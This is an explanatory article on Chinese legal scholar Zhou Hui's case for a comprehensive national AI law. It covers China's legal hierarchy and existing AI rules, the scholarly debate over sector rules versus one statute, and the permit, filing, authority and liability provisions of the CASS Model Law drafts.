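# Zhou Hui's case for a comprehensive AI law in China

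## Zhou Hui and the Chinese AI rules he wants to build on

Zhou Hui is a Chinese legal scholar who argues that China needs a comprehensive AI law, meaning a single statute from the national legislature that covers how people develop, provide and use artificial intelligence in every sector. As of early November 2026, China had no such statute. It governs AI through narrower rules, mostly issued by ministries and regulators, each aimed at one technology or activity. Zhou led the expert group that wrote an unofficial draft of a general law, which first appeared in August 2023. He thinks a general law should carry the narrower rules forward and fill in what they leave out, so his case depends on what those rules already require and how much legal force they have.

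Zhou works at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution. *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of short essays by specialists, lists him as deputy director of the institute's research office for cyber and information law. In 2021, before the chatbot boom, he, Xu Jiujiu, Zhu Yue and others published a book on the principles and rules of AI governance. He also chaired a CASS project on the state of AI ethics review and regulation in China. The project's research group is the named author of CASS's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the Model Law for short. A second version was out by spring 2024.

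In his essay for Yang and colleagues, Zhou names five existing instruments: national rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and ethics review, plus a local regulation from Shenzhen. He credits them as early experiments but objects that their legal rank is too low, which limits what they can cover and what regulators can do under them.

### What a low-ranking rule cannot do

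The National People's Congress (NPC)'s *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the order of ranks. Laws rank below the constitution, and only the NPC or its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, can pass them. Administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below laws. Departmental rules from ministries and agencies and local regulations from provincial and city congresses rank below administrative regulations. A lower text may not contradict a higher one.

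Departmental rules all have equal force, each within its own ministry's field, and the State Council settles conflicts between them. Conflicts between a departmental rule and a local regulation are harder to settle because neither automatically takes precedence. The State Council can itself decide to apply the local regulation, but if it favors the ministry's rule, it must refer the question to the Standing Committee.

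A departmental rule is meant to carry out a law or a State Council measure. Without grounds in one of these, it may not reduce people's rights, add to their obligations or enlarge the powers of the ministry that wrote it. The Legislation Law also reserves some subjects for the legislature, among them crimes and their punishment, the basic civil system and the rules of litigation, so a ministry could not, for instance, create a new crime of misusing AI.

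Penalties and permits are also limited by two National People's Congress statutes, the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) and the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019). The table shows which penalties and permits each rank may create when no higher rule already governs the matter.

| Rank | Who makes it | New penalties | New permits |
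|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Any administrative penalty, including loss of personal freedom | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Any except loss of personal freedom | Yes |
| Local regulation | Provincial and city congresses | Any except loss of personal freedom and revocation of a business licence | Yes, with exceptions |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies | Warnings, public criticism, and fines up to a State Council ceiling | None |

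If a higher-ranking law or regulation has already set a penalty or a permit requirement, a departmental rule may spell out the details but may not go beyond it.

The last column is important to Zhou's case because his draft would require government permits for some AI activities. No ministry could create such a requirement through its own rules, but the State Council could do so through an administrative regulation if no law already governed the matter. The limits on departmental rules are therefore a good argument for regulating AI at least one rank higher, but a weaker argument for a statute.

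That middle rank has no administrative regulation devoted to AI, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. They point to two that overlap with it. One, on protecting minors online, took effect in January 2024, and the other, on network data security, took effect in January 2025.

### The five instruments

The oldest of the five covers recommendation algorithms, which select and rank what people see online. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued it with other departments; Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* dates it to 2021. It mainly requires providers of certain algorithms to register details of them with the regulator, which publishes much of the information. Later rules reuse this registry. By August 2024, according to Wang and colleagues,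 it held 2,579 entries: 1,919 for synthetic media, 446 for information services, 188 for generative AI and 26 at local level.

In 2022, the same regulator and partner departments followed with rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for synthetic media such as deepfakes. The rules apply to services that use algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Providers must label synthetic content so that audiences can recognise it, and they too must file certain algorithms.

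The central text for chatbots and image generators is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven bodies issued them jointly: the internet regulator, the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries for education, science, industry and public security. According to the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the internet regulator approved the Measures on 23 May 2023, the order is dated 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August.

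The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The draft that the regulator released for comment on 11 April 2023 lacked this exemption. In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) credit public feedback for the change. They expected it to reduce the burden on developers and reassure businesses that wanted to use the tools internally. The exemption also leaves a large gap, because a company could train a very powerful model, keep it in-house, and have no obligations under the Measures.

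Providers of AI services to the public must, among other duties, use lawfully sourced training data and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must take steps to prevent discrimination and keep out content that the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. When they find illegal output, they must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it.

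Article 17 adds two requirements for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that could sway or organise large numbers of people. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm in the registry that the recommendation rules set up. The assessment covers the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures, as set out in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*.

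Neither step is formally a permit, and the Measures create none of their own. Article 23 only restates that providers must obtain any permit required by a law or administrative regulation, which is about as much as a departmental rule can do. Still, Jason Zhou of the research organisation Concordia AI, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Model Law, judged that the registry and the security reviews already gave the state strong means of control.

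The penalties show more plainly what the Interim Measures cannot do as a departmental rule. A provider that breaks them faces whatever punishment existing laws and administrative regulations prescribe. Where those prescribe none, regulators may warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction, and they may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The April draft also included fines and termination of the service, but PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) ("Interim Measures Formally Land") notes that the final text dropped both. The Administrative Penalty Law counts an order to suspend business as a penalty, and a departmental rule may not create that penalty. Even the power to suspend a service therefore seems to depend on treating the order as a way of correcting the violation rather than punishing it.

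The Measures cite four statutes as their legal basis: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. A departmental rule cannot impose new obligations without such a basis. None of the four is a general law on AI, and Legal 500 notes that mainland laws and regulations do not define AI.

The Measures contain no expiry date and no explanation of the word "interim" in their title. The word was not in the title of the April draft and first appeared in the softer July text. In Chinese official usage, it marks rules that the issuer expects to revise or replace after gaining more experience. That fits the reading of Duan and colleagues, who saw the final version as more tolerant of a technology that had not yet matured.

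The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the trial measures on science and technology ethics review in the autumn of 2023. The measures apply to research in many fields, including AI. Institutions whose work touches sensitive ethical questions must set up a review committee, and researchers need its approval before they begin. The measures therefore cover laboratory research, which the Interim Measures do not. However, they require ethics review of individual projects and were not written as a safety regime for AI models.

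In 2022, Shenzhen's legislature passed a regulation to promote the AI industry. Much of it sets out how the city government should support AI companies, though it also includes provisions on supervising AI according to risk. Wang and colleagues criticise local AI regulations generally for mostly repeating existing provisions and promoting regional industry. As a special economic zone, Shenzhen has the unusual power to adapt national laws within its own borders, with authorisation from the NPC. That makes it a useful place to try out rules, but a company in Beijing or Shanghai has no duties under its regulation.

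### From a work plan to a vote

The Interim Measures went from public draft to signed order in three months. A national law takes much longer and usually begins with a legislative work plan, which lists the bills and regulations an institution intends to work on.

The Standing Committee has had five-year legislative plans since 1993 and annual ones since 2008, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature. The five-year plan sorts projects by readiness. Category I of the current plan contains 79 of the 130 projects. These are draft laws for which conditions are "relatively ripe," in NPC Observer's translation, and which should come up for deliberation within the five-year term. The State Council's legislative affairs department drafts a separate annual plan for the State Council and must coordinate it with the Standing Committee's plans.

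The State Council's plan also separates bills the council intends to submit to the Standing Committee from bills it is only preparing to submit (预备提请). In Yang and colleagues, the law professor Zheng Zhifeng quotes the 2023 plan as placing a draft AI law in the "prepared for submission" category. A bill in this category is on the government's drafting agenda, but it may not have a finished text and has no set date for reaching the legislature.

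A bill can appear in legislative plans for many years. The revision of the Administrative Reconsideration Law, which governs how people challenge official decisions, was a "backup" item in the Standing Committee's 2013 annual plan. It returned in the plans for 2020 through 2023 and passed in September 2023, according to the legislative history in NPC Observer's *Administrative Reconsideration Law of the People’s Republic of China*. It was also in Category I of three consecutive five-year plans.

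The State Council or another authorised body submits the finished draft to the Standing Committee, explaining why the law is necessary and feasible and how the drafters handled major disagreements. The Council of Chairpersons, a small group of the Standing Committee's leaders, then decides whether to put the bill on the agenda. It also approves the annual legislative plan and decides when a bill goes to a vote, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs*.

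Under the Legislation Law, a bill normally goes through three readings, each at a separate Standing Committee meeting. The sponsor presents the bill at the first. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee reports on the bill's revisions and main issues at the second, and on the results of the deliberations at the third. Two readings are enough if there is broad agreement, and one is enough in an emergency or for a narrow bill that hardly anyone disputes. The Standing Committee normally publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment. To pass, the bill needs the votes of a majority of all Standing Committee members, not just of those present. The president then promulgates the law.

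Disputed bills can take longer. China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026) mentions a securities bill that needed five readings and an administrative compulsion bill that needed six. If disagreement over whether a law is necessary or workable holds up a bill for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end deliberation on it. An important bill is unlikely to be defeated in the final vote. NPC Observer describes recent votes on politically salient bills as mostly unanimous, and considers the Standing Committee unlikely to depart from what the Communist Party leadership has decided. The main dispute over an AI law would take place earlier, while ministries and Party leaders were still deciding whether to have one and what to put in it.

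At that early stage, the Legislation Law allows official drafters to invite experts to take part or to entrust a research institution with writing a technical draft, but it does not require anyone to use the result. In his introduction to the DigiChina forum, Graham Webster recalls that Zhou Hanhua, another CASS scholar, worked on personal data with a team at the request of a government office, and that they produced a draft law in 2005. The official effort then stalled for years, and little of their text survives in the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in 2021.

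## Why Zhou Hui wants one law, and the case for sector rules first

Zhou Hui made his case for an AI law in May 2024, in a short essay for the symposium by Yang and colleagues in Beihang University's social science journal. The editors noted that drafts such as his were by then helping to make support for AI legislation the mainstream view among scholars, who still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and rules.

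Zhou Hui gives five reasons for a comprehensive AI law. Existing rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy and cover too little, several regulators duplicate each other's work, companies need to know their duties in advance, and public support for AI needs a basis in law. Lawmakers can also settle principles now and leave open what they cannot yet decide. Any of these claims could be true even if China did not need a single statute.

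### Limited coverage and too many regulators

Zhou wants a law that sets boundaries for developing, providing and using AI. It would contain general safety measures, plus special provisions for high-risk AI and for developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products are built on.

Zhou is right that existing rules leave a gap, since the Interim Measures exempt models that companies keep in-house. But China could close that gap without a general AI law. The State Council could issue an administrative regulation, or the legislature could add articles to an existing statute.

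The legislature has since taken the second route on a small scale. Cao (2026) reports in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, supports basic AI research and covers AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight. These provisions give ministries a firmer basis for new AI rules than they had when Zhou wrote, but they fall well short of the system he proposes.

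Zhou criticizes the division of AI regulation among many agencies, which he describes with the Chinese idiom "nine dragons governing the water". He wants the law to name one competent authority and list its responsibilities. In the same symposium, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research body, offers some evidence for his complaint. Companies commonly reported struggling to tell how legal duties related to ethical ones, or how the assessment of large models related to ethics review. The assessment and review procedures partly overlapped. Cheng does not say how many companies reported this or how much the duplication burdened them.

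Ministries could merge overlapping assessments through a joint rule, since they already issue rules together. Only a higher authority could put one agency in charge of the others, and a statute would make that decision harder to undo. But the statute would have to take powers from the other agencies or bind them to the lead agency's decisions, or it would just add another regulator. Cheng also favoured a general law but was more cautious about this, suggesting that it leave room for later reform of the coordinating bodies.

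### Predictable duties and public support

Zhou argues that a law should make regulation more predictable for companies. This is one reason he prefers a list of activities that need permits over a system that sorts all AI by risk. He writes that unclear boundaries between risk levels would make it harder for companies to plan and would raise their compliance costs.

In the interview *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (Yao, 2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University, a critic of comprehensive legislation, also accepts that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can promote innovation. A statute is harder to change than a departmental rule, so it gives companies a steadier basis for long-term plans. But a statute is not necessarily clearer than a ministry's rule.

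The argument about public support is stronger, at least for some of the measures Zhou proposes. He wants the state to build computing infrastructure and shared databases, buy AI products and give tax credits to companies that invest in safety. People who release open-source AI free of charge would, under certain conditions, face less liability. Developers would have lighter duties to protect personal information while building foundation models. They could also train on copyrighted works under a statutory licence, which normally requires a fee but not the owner's permission, or under fair use, which requires neither.

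Governments can build data centres and buy software without an AI law, and Shenzhen already has a local regulation to support the industry. But the national legislature would have to act to change the rules on copyright, personal information and civil liability, because national statutes already govern them and a lower-ranking rule cannot override a statute.

According to Cheng, research for the symposium essay found that Chinese developers trained their models mostly on foreign open-source datasets. Copyright made it difficult to collect high-quality Chinese material, such as the papers in the academic database CNKI.

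The legislature could amend the copyright and personal information statutes separately, but a single bill would let lawmakers weigh relief for developers against new duties on them at the same time. That would suit Zhou's aim of balancing development and safety.

Zhou later applied similar reasoning to computing power. In *Regulation Dilemma and Its Solution to the Development of China's Artificial Intelligence Computing Industry* (2025), he and Yan Wenguang describe an industry that needs a lot of capital and energy, relies on fragile supply chains and tends towards monopoly. They propose that the state intervene only after an assessment shows that it needs to. Large companies and large models could then face special requirements, while ordinary companies could face basic ones and smaller companies could be exempt from some of them. One regulator would oversee both safety and development.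 Apart from creating that regulator, a regulation on computing power alone could cover much of this.

### Legislating before the technology settles

Zhou proposed in 2024 that lawmakers write full provisions where research supports them, and elsewhere state a direction and leave room for later additions. This was Zhou's answer to the objection that AI is changing too quickly for a general law.

Other contributors to the symposium developed the idea. Cheng thought the law should be "coarse rather than fine", leaving matters such as road tests for self-driving cars and liability for medical AI to sector laws. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor in Chongqing, pointed out that even the Civil Code, which covers much more mature fields of law, leaves many questions open. He wanted an AI law to leave questions such as property rights in data to later legislation.

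If they are right, uncertainty about AI is not enough reason to wait. Lawmakers could agree on who must assess a dangerous model before they agree on who owns its training data. But this approach conflicts with the goal of predictability. The more the law leaves open, the more companies must depend on the ministries' later rules to learn their duties.

Zhou returned to the problem in "Comprehensive AI Legislation and Its Realisation", published in the last 2025 issue of the law journal *法学研究*. Wang Yi, also of the CASS Institute of Law, cites the article in *Reconstructing Legislative Purposes and Normative Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Legislation from a Trust Worthiness Perspective* (2026) for an approach that combines principles in the statute, detailed supporting rules, and regular updates. Regulators would have authority to revise the technical standards as AI changed.

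Wang Yi also cites the article for a liability scheme that divides an AI system's life into seven stages, from design to retirement. During design and development, the law would presume the responsible party at fault. Training and deployment would combine fault-based liability with strict liability, which applies even to someone who has taken proper care. Once the system served the public, strict liability would be the main rule. This scheme is much more specific than a law of broad principles, and it deals with civil liability, where ministries have little power to make rules.

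For most other duties, ministries would still write the detailed rules, as they do now. The statute would set limits on those rules and give regulators powers that ministries cannot create for themselves. Zhou's "one law" would therefore sit above the sector rules without replacing them.

### The case for sector rules first

Zhi Zhenfeng, another scholar at the CASS Institute of Law, also expects China to have a unified AI law eventually. In a July 2026 interview for the newspaper Legal Daily, Chen Lei's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) ("Give Priority to Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development"), he argued that China should first make rules for particular fields and problems, then pass a general law when conditions are ripe.

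One argument for sector rules first is that China's narrow, quickly written rules already work. Zhi credits them with addressing problems such as harmful algorithms, the risks of generative AI and the misuse of facial recognition, though he offers no measure of their success. Zhou's essay appeared two years before this interview, so it is not a reply to Zhi, but his complaint about coverage is relevant here. How well the narrow rules have worked for public chatbots doesn't tell us whether China needs rules for models that companies keep in-house.

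Zhi also argues that industries use AI so differently that separate rules fit them better, and that a law covering everything may contain only empty principles. This is a serious problem for the "coarse" law that Cheng and Zheng recommended. Zhou's design partly avoids it by adding special provisions for high-risk AI and foundation models. Sector rules fit foundation models poorly. Cheng, citing a British government white paper, noted in the 2024 symposium that general-purpose models span too many fields for any single existing regulator to cover. Zhi's argument is therefore more convincing for AI in cars or hospitals than for the general models behind many products.

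His remaining reason is that court cases, local legislation and legal experiments can provide experience for a later national law. Zhou also wants experiments, but under the national law. His essay proposes special AI zones, where cities would have more freedom to govern AI in their own way. This suggests Zhou would reply that a national law can make experiments easier, so lawmakers need not wait for them to finish.

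Zhi names three conditions for passing a general law. Lawmakers must understand the patterns in how AI develops. They must know how industries use it, so they can decide what to regulate and how strictly. They must also have a good grasp of existing AI rules and how regulators apply them. He does not say how much knowledge would be enough or who would decide.

Zhou's premises also suggest an answer here, though this is again an inference. A technology that keeps changing may never meet the first condition, but a law that leaves some questions open does not depend on it. The other two conditions are more reasonable because lawmakers can study industries and existing rules, and doing so would improve any AI law.

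The two scholars want many of the same reforms. Over the next three to five years, Zhi would clarify the rules on training data and data ownership, and divide liability among developers, providers and users. He also accepts much of Zhou's complaint about legal rank, since he would move the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher rank when the time is right. They disagree about whether these reforms should come one at a time before a general law or as part of it.

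The English version of the interview, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), says that Zhi's higher-ranking rules would replace "administrative regulations", but the Chinese text refers to departmental rules, which rank lower. The English version also combines Zhi's answers with those of Dai Xin, vice dean of Peking University Law School, without saying who said what.

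Dai's position is closer to Zhou's than the merged text suggests. He praises the regulatory tools that China developed for social media, online games and e-commerce and can now reuse for AI. But he thinks new legislation should focus on an overall framework that sets out which social values the industry must respect, who makes which decisions and by what procedures. In the Chinese interview, Zhi is the one who proposes starting with sector rules.

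In May 2026, Yao was more sceptical than Zhi of a general law and called an all-encompassing one "by no means the best path". Yao would rather regulators adjust existing rules quickly in small steps. They could start by reviewing whether the filing procedure for generative AI needs reform, now that nearly 800 models have gone through it.

Yao bases this warning on the European Union, which passed a general AI law early and is still struggling to apply its rules for high-risk uses. Yao expects later changes to be extremely difficult. In 2025 the EU proposed loosening its restrictions on training data. Yao also recalls that many countries copied the EU's earlier data protection law, and that by the time their own laws took effect, the EU had started to question its rules.

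This is good evidence that writing detailed rules too early causes problems, but it is less relevant to a law that leaves many details to regulators. The EU's proposed changes also suggest that lawmakers can revisit a statute fairly soon, even if the process is hard. Zhou accepted in 2024 that an AI law would have to keep changing, and his group published a second version of its draft within nine months of the first. But amending a statute requires getting back onto the legislature's agenda, which revising an unofficial draft does not. Yao's concern about speed is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of the statute, as Zhou's 2025 approach apparently would.

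Zhou Hanhua, the CASS scholar who worked on the 2005 personal data draft, worries more about the kind of law China would get. In *A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Legislation in China* (2024), he distinguishes the existing approach that treats AI as a matter of controlling information from the one that treats it as a technology and an industry to develop. He favours the second, and would amend or repeal provisions across different branches of law in small steps. He warns that a one-size-fits-all law could do damage that is hard to reverse.

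This objection is hard for Zhou Hui to answer. His draft contains many measures to help developers, but he cannot ensure that officials would keep them. Officials could accept his argument for a single law and then write one much more restrictive than his draft.

Mei Xiaying, a law professor in Beijing, argued in *The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) that conditions were not yet fully in place for a unified AI law, because legislative thinking was still adapting to AI and law responds to technology late and only in part. Mei added that a unified law in a new field would have to be both novel and systematic. A senior official of the national legislature also saw no immediate urgency, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025).

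Some supporters of a general law now describe the narrow rules as a step towards it. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who presented a rival scholars' draft in the 2024 symposium, praised the "small, fast and targeted" approach in China Daily in April 2026, but also called it part of a transition to "a more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework".

### Zhou's position from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 version of the Model Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group listed activities that would need permits. It also proposed a national AI office, which a summary of DigiChina's forum describes as a way to prevent fragmented regulation. In May 2024 Zhou defended both ideas and presented them alongside support for computing, data and open source.

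Later that year, in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024) ("Platform Governance of the Safety Risks of AI Foundation Models"), he turned to self-regulation. He argued that the companies behind foundation models are especially well placed to find and reduce the risks, but that their governance bodies lacked authority and were not representative, their ethical codes were too abstract, and they favoured their own interests. He also said they lacked enough computing power for testing. He wanted outside pressure, incentives and help building their capabilities to make self-regulation work better.

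In a lecture on AI legislation at Nanchang University on 7 December 2024, Zhou again called for a designated authority, a list of activities needing permits and support for open source, according to the university's law school. Asked about ethics, he said that leading companies had too little practical guidance, that ethical review was too abstract and too dependent on individual cases, and that the experts involved were not representative or neutral enough. He concluded that China should govern AI through rules. This is an argument for firmer duties than ethical codes provide, but ministries could write many of those duties without a new statute.

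The article from the end of 2025 is the best evidence that Zhou still wanted a single AI law. The term in its title, 综合性立法 ("comprehensive legislation"), could mean either a single statute or a broad body of law. Wang Yi uses the term for one of two models of a dedicated AI law, the other being a law of general provisions. That usage and the proposal for principles backed by detailed rules make a single statute the more likely meaning.

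His remarks from the following weeks are less specific, and Zhi could agree with them. In a December 2025 article on his institute's website, quoted by Cao, Zhou called a sound legal framework a "safety valve" for AI's healthy development and warned that without one the technology's potential could become a risk. He also told China Daily that the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan showed the need for a supportive legal environment.

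In Cao's January 2026 report, the explicit call for a dedicated AI law comes from Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, who complained of scattered rules and uncoordinated oversight. Zhou made much the same complaint in 2024, but the report does not quote him asking for a dedicated law.

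## How Zhou Hui's proposed law would work

Zhou's group wrote its proposal as a complete bill, with deadlines, fines and definitions. Version 1.0 came out on 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect, and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) followed on 16 April 2024. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), version 2.0's drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. Version 3.0 dates from June 2025 and appears to be the latest.

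Version 1.0 has 73 articles, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). Zhou explains the design of version 2.0 in an essay in Yang and colleagues.

### Permits for listed activities

Article 23 of version 1.0 requires a government permit for AI products and services on a "negative list" and only a filing for the rest. Under Article 24, a company must have the permit before it starts developing a listed product, not just before selling it. This part of the bill most clearly needs a text that ranks above ministry rules, since ministries cannot create permits.

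An applicant must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It also needs specialist staff for safety and human supervision, an emergency plan, and adequate premises and funds. The regulator has 10 working days to check the papers and 45 days to decide, which it can extend by 10.

Two of the rules look hard to apply. Article 26 requires every applicant to submit a safety assessment and summaries of logs from its technical safeguards, but a company that has not begun development has little to assess or log. Article 29 requires a new application whenever technical improvements, new uses or new users change the risk, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks could have to reapply constantly unless the regulator ignored small changes.

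The bill does not include the list. In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou wrote that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what was on the list, and that the draft was unclear about how officials would draw it up. Mingli Shi, another contributor, found no details or criteria and warned that a long or vague list could still hold the technology back.

Article 23 requires the regulator to consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, stole or illegally used it. These factors are too general for a company to tell whether its product would be listed. The wording closely follows the Data Security Law's test for classifying data, and suits a database better than an AI system. It leaves out harm that a system causes through its own errors, even though other articles require human control.

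The regulator would also write and update the list, and so decide which AI activities need a permit. Article 73 would require it to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. That would give companies some warning, but the legislature could pass the law without seeing the list.

In his essay on version 2.0, Zhou keeps the negative list but gives no criteria for what belongs on it. A published list would probably be clearer than the risk tiers he rejects, but companies cannot plan around one until the regulator writes it.

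### Filing for larger services

In version 1.0, every provider of an unlisted service, whatever its size, had to file within 10 working days of launch. The filing includes the provider's contact details, the types of algorithm it uses and its own safety assessment. If the papers are complete, the regulator must issue a filing number within 30 working days.

Version 2.0 limits this duty to services that reach a certain number of users, though Zhou gives no figure for the threshold. Smaller services and organisations that only do research do not have to file. Zhou says the aim is to cut the cost of reviews and permits while still controlling the most serious risks.

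The change mainly helps small providers. Pure researchers had no filing duty even in version 1.0, because Article 44 applied only to providers. But both versions require a permit for research on a listed product.

User numbers roughly indicate how many people a service could affect, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A specialised tool that helped 200 customers design toxic chemicals would not have to file unless it was on the negative list. The threshold therefore makes it more important for the list to include dangerous services with few users.

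### Duties for developers, providers and users

The Interim Measures classify both companies that train models and companies that build apps on those models as service providers. The Model Law divides duties more clearly, which Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, considered major progress.

Article 34 shows how the law would divide duties between providers and developers. Suppose a chatbot starts leaking its users' conversations. The provider must act at once and inform the regulator, the model's developer and, normally, the users. The developer must then find out whether the fault arose during development. If it did, the developer must warn the other companies that offer the model and suspend the product until the problem is solved.

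Article 43 gives developers of foundation models extra duties. They must set rules for companies that build on their models and cut off those that seriously break the law. They must also publish a yearly report on their social responsibility and set up an independent body, made up mostly of outsiders, to supervise development.

The definitions need revision, however. In the Chinese text, Article 71 defines a developer as someone who engages *only* in research and development. Read literally, this would exclude a company that both trains a model and sells access to it, so many of the biggest AI companies would be exempt from Article 43. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that exemption.

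Users have few specific duties in version 1.0. The general principles apply to them, but the chapter on obligations covers only developers and providers. Users gain a right to ask for an explanation when an AI product greatly affects their interests. Version 2.0 adds special duties for government bodies and platform operators that provide or use AI.

Many of these duties overlap with data protection law. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, said in the DigiChina forum that companies could handle some of the overlap by extending their existing privacy notices, impact assessments and records. He expected more difficulty where the two laws assign responsibility differently. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a model developer might only be processing data for another company, while under the Model Law it would have duties of its own. The companies' contracts would have to account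 for both. Dorwart also warned that filings and security assessments could overlap.

The later versions only partly address his concern. The lighter personal data duties in version 2.0 help developers of foundation models but do not merge any procedures. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), Zhou, Cao and colleagues propose checking whether new and existing legal texts still suit AI as it changes. Such a review could identify duplicate requirements, but lawmakers or ministries would still have to remove them.

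### One national authority

Article 12 puts a National AI Office in charge of both developing and managing AI. Under Article 51, it would write rules, organise standards, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations.

It could also impose much larger penalties than regulators can under the Interim Measures. A company that refused to correct a violation could be fined up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, the maximum fine would be 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the company could lose its business licence. The managers responsible could each be fined up to 1 million yuan.

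Shi doubted that creating an office would be enough. She wrote that the office would need powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that the law would have to limit the powers of existing agencies. She cited privacy regulation, where the Personal Information Protection Law gave the internet regulator a coordinating role but the market regulator, the industry ministry and the police ministry remained involved.

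The Model Law meets only half of her test. Article 51 gives the new office substantial powers, but Article 12 requires other departments to cooperate according to their existing responsibilities. If a chatbot misled consumers, both the AI office and the market regulator might claim the case.

Chen thought lawmakers had to decide which AI harms existing laws could not address before they could draw the boundary. Identifying those harms is harder than naming a lead agency, and the bill does not do so.

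Zhou says version 2.0 sets out the authority's duties more fully and has it create a committee of AI ethics experts. His essay does not identify any power that another agency would lose, so Shi's objection still applies.

### Relief for careful companies and open source

Version 1.0 already rewarded companies for taking care. Article 69 would spare a company administrative punishment if an evaluation found its compliance system effective. In criminal cases, prosecutors could take such an evaluation into account and decide not to charge the company. Under Article 66, a developer or provider that failed in its duties and caused harm would have to pay compensation unless it proved it was not at fault. These changes to criminal procedure and civil liability need a statute.

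Version 2.0 adds relief from liability for those who exercised due care, as well as tax credits for spending on AI safety. Zhou does not say how large the credits should be or which spending would count. Without a definition, companies could relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

Chen's main complaint about version 1.0 was that it did not treat open-source models separately. He pointed out that researchers who release such models may lack the resources for ongoing compliance work, and that open models put competitive pressure on dominant companies.

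Version 2.0 addresses this criticism more directly than any other raised in the forum. Besides the conditional relief from liability for free open-source AI, it provides for special compliance guidance and encourages the government to buy open-source products. But Zhou describes no relief from permit requirements, so the developer of an open model on the negative list would presumably still need a permit.

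Version 3.0 does more to help AI companies by adding a "safe harbour" that limits the liability of generative AI providers. Zhou and colleagues present this as a way to balance innovation with accountability when it is unclear who or what caused the harm. Cheng Ying had suggested a safe harbour in the 2024 symposium, based on removing material after a complaint. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes an updated scholars' draft, probably this one, that would also clarify when developers of open-source foundation models can rely on fair use for training.

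The third version also offers smaller companies tax incentives and third-party evaluation. Cheng had also argued for helping them, reporting that small AI companies generally knew little about the existing rules and warning that treating all companies alike could give large ones an advantage. Other additions protect whistleblowers and give users more rights.

Zhou attributes the move from version 1.0 to 2.0 to repeated public discussion and progress in AI governance, without crediting anyone in particular, so it is unclear whether critics prompted the changes.

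### Three invented companies

Three invented companies show what the law would change in practice. Gridwell develops AI that controls electricity grids and sells it to power companies. Chatfield runs a public chatbot with 50 million users. Benchlab trains a large foundation model but doesn't let anyone outside the laboratory use it.

The example assumes that the negative list includes grid control but not the other two activities, and that Chatfield is above the user threshold. It combines the articles from version 1.0 with the filing threshold from version 2.0.

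| Company | Interim Measures | Model Law |
|---|---|---|
| Gridwell | No duties, because it does not offer generated content to the public | Get a permit before development; assess safety; keep technical records; ensure that people can take control at any time |
| Chatfield | Carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm; meet the rules on training data and content | Test before launch; file within 10 working days afterwards; tell users they are dealing with AI; audit the service every two years |
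| Benchlab | No duties, because it does not serve the public | No permit or filing; manage risks; follow national rules on safety assessment and ethics review; set up independent supervision and publish a yearly report |

Gridwell would see the biggest change. The Interim Measures do not apply to it, although other laws on infrastructure and cybersecurity might. Under the Model Law, it would need permission before beginning development.

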